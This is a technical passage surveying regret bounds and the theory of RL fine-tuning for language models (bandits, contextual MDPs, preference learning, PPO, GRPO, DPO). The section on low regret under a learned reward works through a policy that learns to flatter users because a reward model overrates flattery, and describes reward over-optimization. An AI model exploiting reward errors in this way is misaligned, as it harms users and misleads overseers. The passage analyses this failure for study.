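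Their learner tries every action once, then follows the softmax rule known as Boltzmann exploration, with a strength that increases over time. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that this rule can fail with two actions. Under the assumption about the prior, the learner's regret averaged over problems is of order m + T/m, up to logarithmic factors, which is of order √T when m is about √T. In the simulations with 50,000 rounds, the strength at m ≈ √T is about 41·log t, far above the 2·log t at which the rule can fail with two actions. Here, an unlucky first trial of a good action adds little regret because plenty of others are nearly as good.

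In simulations with 20 actions and 50,000 rounds, the softmax rule had an average regret of 604, compared with 102 for Thompson sampling, a standard method that keeps track of uncertainty. With 400 actions and 5,000 rounds, the softmax rule had slightly lower regret than Thompson sampling, 398 against 444. Regret also depended heavily on the prior. With 50 actions, making near-perfect actions rarer increased the regret of the purely greedy version about ninefold, from 43 to 389.

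GRPO also draws several responses and favors the better ones without tracking uncertainty. Overman and Bayati describe the connection as "only a structural analogy and not a formal result about GRPO". In the analogy, a reference model with a reasonable chance of answering correctly corresponds to the prior. But the theorem assumes that actions are unrelated and that the learner can return to the same m actions for T rounds. In fine-tuning, prompts vary, and the model may never write the same long response twice. The regret is also relative to the best of the m actions, which may not be close to the best possible text.

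### One token at a time

Treating each token as an action reduces the number of choices at each step to 100,000. The problem becomes a Markov decision process (MDP), in which an action earns a reward and determines the next state. For text, choosing a token adds it to the state. Foster and colleagues point out that the problem is statistically equivalent to a contextual bandit because these transitions are known and deterministic. Treating tokens as actions therefore can't reduce the number of scores a learner needs unless it also brings new structure or feedback.

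Choosing one token at a time could improve coverage. Suppose the reference model gives each correct next token a probability of one half. Over 100 tokens, the whole response has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so finding it by sampling complete responses would take about 10³⁰ draws. A learner that could choose each token separately would need only a few draws per token. Foster and colleagues prove that a token-by-token version of SpannerSampling can achieve this kind of reduction. It must be able to restart from any partial response, and the penalized optimum at every position must be a simple linear adjustment of the reference model. A linear reward for the whole response does not guarantee this second condition.

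More frequent feedback can also help. If a checker reports after every token whether the response is still correct, the guarantee of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu grows in proportion to the response length times a token-level measure of coverage. At worst, that measure is proportional to the vocabulary size. For a 100-token response and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the product is then about 100 × 100,000 = 10⁷ instead of 10⁵⁰⁰.

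Clay and colleagues likewise report that models can learn behavior they almost never showed at first if the reward gives partial credit. For the film quotation, they based partial credit on the edit distance between the output and the target, which requires knowing the target in advance. For a mathematics problem, they had another language model award credit for five known parts of the solution. Reliable partial credit is much harder to give for a problem that no one has solved.

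### The bound for contextual MDPs

In February 2026, Levy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual MDPs*, extended the approach of OPO-CMAB to problems with several steps. In each of T episodes, the learner sees a context and then takes H actions, one after another. The context can affect both the losses and the transitions between states. With S states and A actions in each state, the regret of their algorithm, OPO-CMDP, is of order

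H⁴·√(T·S·A·log(|F|·|P|))

up to logarithmic factors, with high probability. P is a class of candidate transition rules, and the theorem assumes that it contains the true rule, just as F must contain the true loss.

The algorithm again applies the exponential update with a bonus, but to the predicted total loss from each step onward. The bonus depends on how often past policies would have reached a state and taken an action there. Unlike in a bandit, the learner can't compute this from the policies alone, because it also depends on the unknown transitions. Levy and colleagues therefore re-evaluate all past policies under the latest estimate of the transitions. The previous best bound, from 2024, had S⁴·A³ under the square root in place of S·A. For 1,000 states and ten actions, the new bound is smaller by a factor of about 300,000, ignoring the dependence on H. It matches the known lower bound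 except for a factor of H^3.5.

For text, the prompt is the context and the state is the response so far. Before the last token of a 100-token response, there are 100,000⁹⁹ = 10⁴⁹⁵ possible partial responses. Multiplying by the 100,000 possible tokens gives S·A of about 10⁵⁰⁰, the same number as before. H⁴ is another factor of 10⁸, so the bound is worse than the one for a bandit whose actions are whole responses. The transitions are known for text, but that only removes |P| from the logarithm.

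The bound could be useful if a small number of states captured everything about the text that affects the reward. Levy and colleagues mention problems with small hidden state spaces as future work. Even then, the bound's dependence on H would be a problem. Ignoring constants and other logarithms, with 1,000 states, ten actions, ten steps and a million functions in each class, the bound falls below H·T, the largest possible regret, only after about 280 billion episodes.

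### When a response changes what comes next

The division into steps matters for an agent that uses tools, because its earlier responses help determine its later contexts. If a developer treated each turn as a separate bandit round, regret would measure the wrong thing. Suppose that in its first turn the agent deletes a file it will need. Every later response then earns 0, including the best possible one, so the agent has no further regret even though it has ruined the task. The contexts also no longer come from a fixed distribution, which the proofs for both 2026 bandit algorithms require.

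One could treat the whole interaction as a single action if the tools always gave the same output for the same commands, because the sequence of commands would then determine the result. With unpredictable tools or a human user, the agent has to adapt to what it sees. A single action would then have to be a plan that covers every possible reply, and there are far more such plans than texts.

A contextual MDP can represent these tasks, but its assumptions become harder to satisfy. The states include tool outputs or users' messages as well as the model's own text, and the transitions are no longer known. The class P would have to contain an accurate model of how the software or the person responds. Methods that restart from a partial response also need to return the environment to an earlier state. This is often possible with a sandboxed file system, but not with a person, who will remember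 the last message.

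## What can a bound guarantee when the reward is learned from human comparisons?

The bounds so far assume that the learner observes noisy scores whose average is the true reward. Developers often have only people's choices between pairs of responses. If people keep comparing new responses throughout training, and the learner's class of functions contains the rule behind their choices, the learner can still keep regret to the order of √T. If developers instead fit a reward model once and then train against it, a regret bound covers only the learned reward, and regret under the true reward can grow in proportion to T.

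### What a comparison reveals

The standard model of these choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a reward, and that a person prefers response a to response b with probability

σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The function σ is called the logistic function. Developers fit a reward model by looking for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

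The choices depend only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the choice probabilities, so comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of reward. Neither the best response nor the KL-penalized optimum depends on that level, but the data must contain different responses to the same prompt. Two samples from the earlier policy that answers "Sydney" with probability 0.998 differ only about 0.4% of the time, and the remaining comparisons give no information about the reward. Zhao and colleagues' 2024 analysis therefore measures coverage for comparisons by how much the difference between two reward functions varies across the reference model's responses to one prompt.

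A comparison also says little about the size of a large difference. The slope of σ shows how much the probability of winning changes when the difference in reward changes slightly:

| Difference in reward | Probability that the better response wins | Slope | Comparisons needed to estimate the difference to within about 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 89 |
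| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 600 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 88,000 |

The last column gives the number of comparisons at which the standard error is 0.5.

Keeping all rewards between 0 and 1, as in earlier sections, would avoid the bottom rows, but under the Bradley–Terry model people would then prefer the best possible response to the worst only 73% of the time. For a preference that holds 99.9% of the time, the rewards must differ by about 6.9. Questions with one correct answer can easily produce preferences that strong.

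### The exponential factor

Comparison data limits the error in predicted winning probabilities. To turn this into a limit on the error in rewards, the usual proofs divide by the smallest slope of the function that maps reward differences to winning probabilities. If the model allows rewards to differ by at most B, this slope is about exp(−B), so the bound includes a factor of about exp(B).

In the earlier example, Zhao and colleagues' two-stage method needed about 1,000 numerical scores in the first stage and 10,000 in the second. With comparisons, both numbers grow by a factor of exp(B), to about 2,700 and 27,000 if B = 1, and to about 22 million and 220 million if B = 10. Their lower bound for comparisons doesn't contain this factor, so the gap between the upper and lower bounds could come from the algorithm or from the proof.

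Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the problem to the choice of comparisons. Suppose that two good responses have rewards of 10 and 9, and a bad one has a reward of 0. If people compare the good responses with each other, the better one wins 73% of the time, and a few dozen comparisons are usually enough to identify it. If people instead compare each good response with the bad one, the better one loses about 5 times in 100,000 and the other about 12 times, so it takes far more comparisons to tell which is better. Some earlier methods have a similar problem because they always draw the second response from the reference model. Once the policy is clearly better than the reference model, it wins nearly every comparison, and further comparisons add almost no information.

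Their algorithm, SE-POPO, raises the standard of comparison in stages. Each stage works as follows.

1. The learner fixes a comparison policy, which in the first stage is the reference model.
2. For T rounds, it draws one response from its current policy and one from the comparison policy, and a person picks the better one. After each round it refits the policy by a version of DPO, with a bonus for policies that would often beat the comparison policy if their implied rewards were right.
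3. It picks one of the T policies at random as the comparison policy for the next stage.

The number of stages is B, rounded up. While the comparison policy is poor, the learner can't tell which of its good responses is best, but it can find responses that nearly always win, and these must be better than the comparison policy's responses by at least a constant amount. After enough stages, the comparison response is usually almost as good as the learner's own. Chen and colleagues prove that when the learner's response is better than the comparison response by at most 1, its reward falls short of the best response's by at most 20·B times its shortfall in winning probability, so the last stage needs no exponential factor.

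The number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best policy is then of order

d·B⁷·log(|F|/δ) / ε²

where the winning probabilities are linear in d known features. The theorem also assumes that F contains the true reward function, that the best policy has a moderate KL divergence from the reference model, and that λ shrinks faster than 1/√T. An appendix extends the result to more general classes.

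At B = 10, B⁷ is ten million, while exp(B) is only 22,000. Ignoring constants, B⁷ stays larger until B reaches about 21.5, when the worst response would beat the best about once in two billion comparisons. The advice to compare responses of similar quality seems more useful in practice than the bound. Chen and colleagues tested this advice by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with iterative DPO. After the second iteration, the model's win rate against its starting point was about 87% whether the second response came from the current policy or from the starting model. The average reward, on the training reward model's own scale, was 0.74 higher when both responses came from the current policy.

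### Dueling bandits

A dueling bandit is a bandit problem with comparison feedback. In the contextual version, the learner sees a context, picks two actions and observes only which one wins. Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, gave the first efficient algorithm with the optimal regret rate for general function classes.

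They don't assume that preferences come from rewards. Let f(a, b) be the probability that a beats b, minus the probability that b beats a, in the current context. If the learner picks the pair (aₜ, bₜ), its best-response regret for the round is

the largest value, over all actions a, of the average of ½·f(a, aₜ) + ½·f(a, bₜ)

where the average is over the learner's random choice. A learner has zero regret if no opponent who knew the preferences could beat it more often than it wins. This definition still makes sense when preferences go in a circle. If people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, all equally strongly, no single action is best, but a learner that chooses among the three at random has zero regret.

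The algorithm uses an online regression oracle, as SquareCB does, to predict the outcome of every possible duel. For a finite class F of preference functions, the algorithm's best-response regret is of order √(A·T·log|F|), the same rate as with numerical scores.

A short calculation, which isn't in the paper, converts this regret into lost reward under the Bradley–Terry model. As the difference in reward grows, f rises more and more slowly. A difference of Δ therefore produces an advantage of at least Δ/B times the advantage at the full range B. So the reward lost, averaged over the two chosen responses, is at most

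B / (2σ(B) − 1)

times the best-response regret. This factor is 2.2 for B = 1 and about 10 for B = 10, so there is no exponential factor here either. The learner can duel any two actions, including two good ones, which is the same freedom that SE-POPO exploits. What remains is the factor A, which rules the bound out when an action is a whole text. SE-POPO's bound contains d instead.

Realizability matters more than usual in this setting. Saha and Krishnamurthy note that without it, no algorithm can guarantee best-response regret that grows more slowly than T. A learner can still achieve the weaker goal of competing with the best policy from a fixed set.

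### Low regret on the wrong reward

In the usual fine-tuning pipeline, people compare responses first, and the developer then trains for many rounds against a fixed reward model r̂. The learner observes r̂ exactly, so a regret theorem for scored responses applies with r̂ as the reward. To see what it implies about the true reward r, compare the learner's policy πₜ with the best policy π*. Writing r(π) for the average reward of a policy,

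r(π*) − r(πₜ) = [r̂(π*) − r̂(πₜ)] + [r(π*) − r̂(π*)] + [r̂(πₜ) − r(πₜ)]

The theorem bounds only the first bracket. If r̂ is off by at most ε everywhere, the other two add up to at most 2ε, so

true regret ≤ regret on the learned reward + 2·ε·T

The last term can be large. In the earlier example of two responses with true rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, errors of 0.06 made the worse one look better. If a fixed reward model makes those errors, an algorithm with optimal regret on r̂ soon settles on the worse response. After a million rounds, its regret on the learned reward might be about 1,000, while its true regret is close to 100,000.

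A developer also doesn't know the largest error of a reward model, only its average error on test data. Consider a prompt on which ordinary responses have a reward of 0.5 and the reward model scores them correctly. A few responses flatter the user and have a true reward of 0, but the model gives them 1. If the reference model writes flattering responses once in 1,000 samples, the average error on its samples is only 0.001. The penalized optimum for the learned reward nevertheless looks like this:

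| λ | Probability of flattery | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.012 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Fluri and colleagues prove a general version of this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). If the data gives every response some probability, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error, however small, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model with that error leads to a policy with high regret. They show that similar problems persist when the developer regularizes the policy, for example with the KL penalty.

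The penalty gives some protection against errors in the learned reward. If learned rewards stay between 0 and 1, the average error on the penalized optimum's responses is at most exp(1/λ) times the average error on the reference model's, as in the analysis of fixed datasets. At λ = 0.2 that factor is 148, so a test error of 0.001 limits the error on the optimum's responses to about 0.15, which is low enough to be useful. At λ = 0.1 the factor is 22,000, and guaranteeing an error below 0.1 would require a test error below about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

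Without a cap on the learned reward, even a strong penalty may fail, because a reward model could give a score of 1,000 to a text that appears in no comparison. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers can clip or normalize a reward model's scores. They consider the lack of such a limit a weakness of DPO, which has no separate scores to clip.

### Measuring over-optimization

Over-optimization means that training keeps raising the learned reward after the true reward has started to fall. To measure it, researchers usually replace the human judges with a fixed model and treat its score as the true reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained smaller reward models on the fixed model's judgments and then optimized policies against them. As the policy moved away from the reference model it started from, the fixed model's score rose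 and then fell, while the learned score kept rising. Larger reward models and more data delayed the decline. Adding a KL penalty didn't measurably improve the true score at a given distance from the reference model, although they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

The experiments by Chen and colleagues show how hard the problem is to recognize without such a stand-in. Their models' average response length roughly doubled over three iterations, from 1,182 to between 2,257 and 2,358 depending on the method. The two methods with an exploration bonus produced the longest responses. They explain that the bonus favors longer texts because it lowers the probability of the comparison response. A version of the bonus with an additional term might counteract this, but they couldn't implement it efficiently.

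Longer responses aren't necessarily worse. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark with a separate AI judge, the length-corrected win rate rose from 10% to between 36% and 40%, with no sign of collapse. Chen and colleagues nevertheless put more weight on tests scored by the training reward model, arguing that in real use the same people would judge both training and deployment. That argument works for people, but when a learned model replaces them, using it for both training and testing can show that an algorithm optimizes efficiently but not whether it over-optimizes, because the test repeats any error that training exploited.

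### When the class is wrong

More comparisons reduce the error of a reward model only as far as its class F allows. DPO has no separate reward model, so one might hope that it avoids the problem. It relies on the formula for the penalized optimum, solved for the reward:

r(x, a) = λ·log(π*(a | x) / π0(a | x)) + λ·log Z(x)

The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in every difference between their rewards. DPO therefore uses λ·log(π/π0) as the reward in the Bradley–Terry model and fits the policy directly to people's choices, so the policy class must also serve as the reward class.

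In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compare DPO with two-stage training, which first fits a reward model and then optimizes a policy against it. They assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization, so any remaining loss comes from the limits of the reward and policy classes. They measure performance by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

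| Reward class contains the true reward | Policy class contains the penalized optimum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods are optimal |
| Yes | No | Two-stage training finds the best policy in the class; DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO is optimal; two-stage training can do worse |
| No | No | Either can be better |

The Australian prompts illustrate the third row. If the reward model's output doesn't depend on the prompt, "Canberra" and "Sydney" win equally often overall and get the same learned reward, so a policy trained on that reward can still lose 0.4 per round, as before. DPO doesn't have this problem if the policy's output depends on the prompt.

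For the second row, suppose instead that the reward model reads the prompt but the policy cannot, so the policy must give two responses a and b the same probabilities on every prompt. On a quarter of prompts a is better by 10, and on the rest b is better by 1. On average a is better by 1.75, and two-stage training with a uniform reference model and λ = 1 gives it a probability of 0.85. But a wins only 45% of the comparisons, because each comparison counts as one win however large the advantage, so DPO gives it a probability of 0.45. New comparisons between a and b would come out the same way. Shi and colleagues show that collecting new comparisons during training, even with a specially designed sampling method, cannot always close this gap.

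Collecting new comparisons during training can help when the reward class doesn't contain the true reward and the policy class doesn't contain the optimal policy. If the two classes are also equivalent, two-stage training and ordinary DPO produce equally good policies, and Shi and colleagues give an example in which online DPO beats both. A class that can't fit the true reward everywhere can still fit it well on the responses that the current policy tends to give.

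In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) reach a conclusion more favorable to DPO when rewards are linear and policies have linear scores. If the best function in the reward class is off by at most ε, their bound for two-stage training contains a term 2ε that more data can't remove. For DPO, the corresponding term is at most of order λ times the KL divergence between the best policy in the class and the true penalized optimum. They suggest making λ of order 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so that this term vanishes as n grows.

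That works only if the divergence stays bounded as λ shrinks, as they assume. By the identity for penalized regret, λ times this divergence is the penalized regret of the best policy in the class. If every policy in the class gives up at least 0.1 of true reward, this regret tends to at least 0.1 as λ goes to zero, provided the penalties vanish. The divergence then grows without bound, so choosing a smaller λ can't compensate for a policy class that lacks good policies.

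In practice, the policy may be harder to represent than the reward. A reward model only has to score complete responses, whereas the probability of each token under the penalized optimum depends on the rewards of all possible continuations and on how likely the reference model is to write them. Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is therefore more likely than a reward model of the same size to fail to represent its optimum. They give this as a reason why developers can often use a reward model much smaller than the policy, as InstructGPT did with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy.

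The same difference can matter when both classes are right but data is limited. Shi and colleagues constructed a two-token task in which the unknown part of the true reward depends on only k of d features, while the corresponding part of DPO's policy depends on all of them. They prove that, with n comparisons, a reward model's squared error is at most of order √(k·log d / n) and DPO's is at least of order d/n. With d = 1,000, k = 10 and n = 5,000, the bounds are about 0.12 and 0.20, ignoring constants. But d/n falls faster as n grows, so beyond roughly 14,500 comparisons the bounds no longer show that the reward model is better.

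Shi and colleagues also tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using a fixed reward model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers, and the learned reward by training only its last layers. Two-stage training did better with the weak policy and the true reward, while online DPO did better with the full policy and the weak reward. Online DPO seems to have received new labels from the true reward throughout training, so its advantage may come from those labels as well as from the difference in model classes. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 stored comparisons, reward models predicted preferences better than DPO's implied rewards when data was scarce.

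### What new labels can fix

A natural way to address over-optimization is to have people compare the trained policy's new responses, refit the reward model and train again. This would work quickly in the flattery example. At λ = 0.1 the policy flatters the user 13% of the time, so even 100 new pairs would usually include about 20 that compare a flattering response with an ordinary one, and people would tend to reject the flattery.

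Zhao and colleagues' two-stage method formalizes this and needs only two rounds of labels. The guarantee holds if F contains the true reward, people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, the reference model has good coverage, and the learner can compute each penalized optimum. Coverage matters because, if the reference model never produces flattering responses, the first round of labels provides no evidence of whether the reward model would overrate them.

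Low regret over a whole run also requires the number of labels to grow with the number of training rounds. If labeling stops after n comparisons, the errors in the estimated rewards stay at about 1/√n, so regret over T rounds can be of order T/√n. This is as small as √T only if n is of order T. A developer who needs only a good final policy can stop labeling much sooner, but further training against the same reward model won't reduce the part of the policy's error that comes from the labels.

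New labels correct a reward model only where its rankings differ from the labelers'. If labelers tend to choose the more confident of two answers without checking the facts, more comparisons will teach the model to reward confidence more reliably. The regret bound would still hold for the reward that explains their choices, even if users were worse off.

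## How far are PPO, GRPO and DPO from the algorithms with proofs?

No published regret bound seems to cover PPO, GRPO or DPO in the form that developers use. PPO and GRPO estimate rewards differently from the exponential update, soon discard old data and only approximate the update's change to the policy. DPO in its original form collects no data. Most theorems about PPO and GRPO show only that the gradient becomes small. The strongest result bounds the final policy's error for a simplified PPO that keeps updating its reference model.

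### The three objectives

PPO collects a batch of responses with the current policy, πold, and then takes several gradient steps on that batch. This saves data because, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, simpler methods discard each batch after one step. For each token, let w be its new probability divided by its probability under πold. Let Â be the token's advantage, an estimate of how much better the response turned out than the critic expected. PPO maximizes the average over tokens of

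min{w·Â, clip(w, 1 − c, 1 + c)·Â}

where the clip function moves w to the nearest point between 1 − c and 1 + c, and c is a small number such as 0.2.

At the first step every w is 1, so PPO follows the plain policy gradient with Â in place of the reward. Clipping can take effect from the second step. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 under πold. The objective stops rising once the probability passes 0.12 if Â is positive, or falls below 0.08 if Â is negative. But if Â is negative and the probability has risen to 0.30, the minimum is the unclipped term, so the gradient still pushes the probability down. Clipping doesn't strictly confine the probability to this range, because updates for other tokens can move it outside.

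In GRPO, which compares G responses to the same prompt, every token of response i gets the advantage

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the G scores) / (standard deviation of the G scores)

If one of eight responses scores 1 for being correct and the others score 0, GRPO gives the correct one an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38. It uses these advantages in PPO's clipped objective, averages over the tokens of each response and then over the group, and subtracts λ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Suk and Duan (2025) note in *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* that many implementations set λ to zero.

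If people preferred response a to response b, DPO's loss is

−log σ(λ·log(π(a | x)/π0(a | x)) − λ·log(π(b | x)/π0(b | x)))

Training starts at π = π0, where the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With λ = 0.1, doubling the probability of a and halving that of b reduces the loss to 0.63. The loss depends only on how much a's probability changes relative to b's, so dividing a's by two and b's by eight gives the same loss. In that case, the preferred response has become less likely, and the freed probability has gone to responses that nobody compared.

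### Against the exponential update

The table sets the three methods beside vanilla policy optimization, the algorithm for which Attias and colleagues proved the optimal rate without a bonus.

| | Vanilla policy optimization | PPO | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward estimate | A predictor fitted by regression | Scores of sampled responses, compared with a critic | Scores of sampled responses, compared with their group | Stored comparisons, fitted directly by the policy |
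| Old data | Every refit uses all past rounds | A few steps per batch, then discarded | A few steps per batch, then discarded | The same comparisons throughout |
| Actions not sampled | Each moves by its own predicted loss | Move only as a side effect | Move only as a side effect | Move only as a side effect |
| Step | Exact in every context | Clipped gradient steps | Clipped gradient steps with rescaled advantages | Gradient steps on the loss |
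| Exploration | Slow change from a uniform policy | Sampling from the current policy | Several samples per prompt from the current policy | None |
| Starting policy | Uniform | Pretrained model | Pretrained model | Pretrained model |

PPO and GRPO discard sampled scores after using them, so they resemble the softmax policy gradient, which can settle on the wrong action after lucky early samples. PPO's critic learns from past batches, but it doesn't separately estimate the score of each response the model might have written.

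The exactness of the step matters because the proof by Attias and colleagues treats each context separately, using a formula in which an action's probability depends only on the predicted losses in that context. A language model uses the same weights for all prompts, so a step for one prompt also changes the probabilities of responses to others. Suppose that a response's score is the sum of a number shared by all prompts and a number specific to the prompt. A gradient step that raises the score of "Canberra" on a question about Australia's capital raises both numbers equally. The score of "Canberra" on a question about Australia's largest city then rises half as much, even though it is the wrong answer to that question.

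The proof would probably still hold with some interference. Over t rounds, an action with gap Δ loses about η·t·Δ in log-probability relative to the best action, so interference that stayed well below this amount would not stop a bad action from becoming unlikely. Nobody seems to have shown that training a large network keeps the interference that small.

Suk and Duan illustrate the problem with a simulation that used 100 actions, contexts made of ten numbers, and a policy whose weights were shared across contexts. The learner followed exact gradients, but only on training contexts where it already succeeded between 20% and 80% of the time. On 500 other contexts, success either rose quickly or failed to improve. It rose faster where the signal for improvement was about as strong as on the training contexts.

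DPO on fixed data has no cumulative regret to bound, so one can judge only its final policy.

### When a whole group gets the same score

If all the responses in a GRPO group get the same score, each score equals the mean, so the numerator of every advantage is zero. The standard deviation in the denominator is also zero, so programs usually add a small constant to it, which makes every advantage zero. The reward then contributes nothing to the gradient for that prompt. If λ is positive, the KL term still pulls the policy toward the reference model.

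On hard prompts, every response in a group often fails. With a success probability of 0.01 and eight samples, all eight fail with probability 0.99⁸, or about 92%. On average, the model has to write about 13 groups, or 104 responses, before one group contains both a success and a failure. Groups of 64 would still be uninformative about 53% of the time. If the model solves a prompt 99% of the time, all eight responses succeed equally often, although there is little left to learn from that prompt.

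A regression-based learner would use the eight failures to lower its predicted reward for those responses and similar ones, so untried kinds of response would rank higher by comparison. GRPO keeps no reward predictions that it could update this way. DAPO, a 2025 variant, filters out groups in which every response is correct or every response is wrong. This stops them from diluting the batch but doesn't recover the computation spent on them.

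### Bias from normalization and clipping

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes what GRPO maximizes. Suppose responses are scored pass or fail, and let p be the probability of success on a prompt. The standard deviation of the score is √(p·(1 − p)). With a large group, and ignoring clipping and response length, GRPO's average update is therefore ∇p / √(p·(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p). So GRPO does gradient ascent on the average of 2·arcsin(√p) over prompts, whereas the expected reward is the average of p.

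The two objectives can rank policies differently. Suppose that shared weights force a choice between a policy that solves two prompts 90% and 50% of the time and one that solves them 100% and 38% of the time. The first has the higher average, 70% against 69%, but the second has the higher sum of arcsines, 4.5 against 4.1. If each prompt had its own weights, the objectives would not conflict, since maximizing either one would move every p toward 1.

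Clipping creates bias differently, by dropping some responses from the gradient estimate. Weighting each old response by w accounts for its coming from an earlier policy, so without clipping the estimate is right on average for the current policy. A response whose probability has tripled should count three times, but clipping gives it no weight if its advantage is positive. This keeps a few responses with very large w from dominating the update.

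*Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies this trade-off in systems where some machines write responses while another updates the model, so the training data may be many updates old. Its variant, GMC-GRPO, uses one ratio for the whole response and scales down an entire group when the group's average ratio is too high. With responses 128 updates old, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 59% on MATH500, a set of math problems, versus 35% for ordinary GRPO. With fresh responses, the methods ended up about equal.

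Clipping bias accounts for only part of that difference. TIC-GRPO, which also uses one ratio per response but drops any response whose ratio is too high, reached 55%. Most of the improvement over GRPO therefore came with the switch to whole-response ratios and a firm limit on their influence. Ordinary GRPO has no such limit, because it keeps the gradient of a token with a negative advantage no matter how large the token's ratio is.

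### Starting from a good model

Starting from a pretrained model that already gives good responses fairly often does not always make up for weak exploration. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the plain policy gradient with an example. The paper measures coverage by C, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of an optimal response. In the example, C is at most 6 at the start, so a handful of samples would usually include an optimal response. Yet the number of gradient steps needed to come within ε of the best reward grows exponentially with 1/√ε, even with a single prompt, exact gradients and a separate score for each response.

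This happens because expected reward can rise while the best response becomes rarer. Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. One gradient step with η = 1 raises the expected reward from 0.820 to 0.831 but lowers the probability of the best response from 0.100 to 0.097. The second-best response gains most because the policy produces it so often. An exponential update with the true rewards and the same η would raise the best response's probability to 0.116. In the problem that Huang and colleagues construct, these decreases accumulate until the best response is exponentially rare and the gradient has nearly vanished.

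A KL penalty toward the original model doesn't prevent this. To allow a nearly optimal policy, λ has to be of order ε, and so weak a penalty pushes back only after the best response has almost disappeared. Huang and colleagues instead use a strong penalty and repeatedly reset the reference model to the latest policy. If the learner solved each penalized problem exactly, its policy after k resets would be

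πₖ(a | x) = π0(a | x)·exp(k·r(x, a)/λ), renormalized

which is the exponential update with known rewards, started from the pretrained model. Its expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most λ·log C/k. With C = 1,000 and λ = 1, 70 resets bring the shortfall below 0.1.

A real learner solves each problem only approximately. Huang and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting errors for PPO-NoClip, a simplified PPO without clipping, assuming that both the rewards and the policy's scores are linear in the same d known features. Coming within ε of the best reward takes on the order of C·d/ε³ scored responses, ignoring logarithms and factors for the size of the features and rewards. With C = 1,000, d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10⁸ responses.

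Their theorem concerns the final policy, but a regret bound seems to follow from it by a short deduction that the paper doesn't make. The accuracy required for a long run is more than enough for a shorter one, so the guarantee also holds after every earlier reset. PPO-NoClip writes each batch with the policy from the latest reset, and the shortfalls of those policies fall like 1/k. Adding them up over a run of T responses gives regret of order

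(C·d)^(1/3)·T^(2/3)

up to the same factors. For the example above, this is about 0.1 per response after 10⁸ responses. The growth is faster than √T, and the algorithm is not the PPO that developers run, but the bound depends on coverage in place of A.

The result for PPO-Lite, a clipped version, also assumes that the policy class contains every intermediate optimum and that an unspecified procedure nearly maximizes the clipped objective each time. PPO-Lite clips much less tightly than usual. For rewards between −1 and 1 and λ = 1, the theorem lets the probability ratio of a whole response range from 0.14 to 7.4, whereas practical PPO often holds each token's ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. Huang and colleagues find that clipping limits the number of samples needed when ratios might otherwise grow large, while the KL penalty makes the optimization tractable. Neither theorem covers GRPO's division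 by the standard deviation.

### What the other convergence proofs cover

Suk and Duan analyze how the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), change during training on a single prompt with pass-or-fail scoring. A step of length η raises the log-odds by η·m, with an error of at most a constant times η², where m measures how well the step's direction separates correct responses from incorrect ones. If η is small enough relative to m, each step raises the log-odds by at least η·m/2. If η·m is then 0.01 at every step, the success rate p rises from 1% to 99% within about 1,840 steps.

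Under these assumptions, total regret, the sum of 1 − p over an unlimited run, is at most about log(1/0.01)/0.005, or 920. This bound requires a single prompt, updates free of sampling noise and an m that never shrinks. GRPO, however, estimates its direction from a few samples and must handle many prompts at once.

When η is too large, the success rate can fall to zero even though every step points in the right direction, because a long step may lower the probability of most wrong responses but greatly raise that of a few. Suk and Duan prove that this happens on some problems, and that the safe step size shrinks in inverse proportion to response length, which supports GRPO's practice of averaging over tokens. They also conjecture that dividing by the standard deviation explains why training sometimes stalls below 100% success. Near p = 1, their safe step shrinks like 1 − p, but GRPO's step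 shrinks only like √(1 − p), which is ten times larger at p = 0.99. Their condition is sufficient for convergence, but they don't prove that violating it near p = 1 causes stalling.

He and colleagues cover many prompts and sampled gradients, but they prove a weaker guarantee, which bounds the average squared length of the gradient. For GMC-GRPO, this average is of order 1/√N after N updates, unless the delays are very long. They assume that the gradient of each token's log-probability changes smoothly with the network's weights, that no token's probability falls below a fixed minimum, and that delays don't distort which responses reach the learner. They credit the 2025 paper that introduced TIC-GRPO with the first rigorous convergence analysis of a GRPO-style method.

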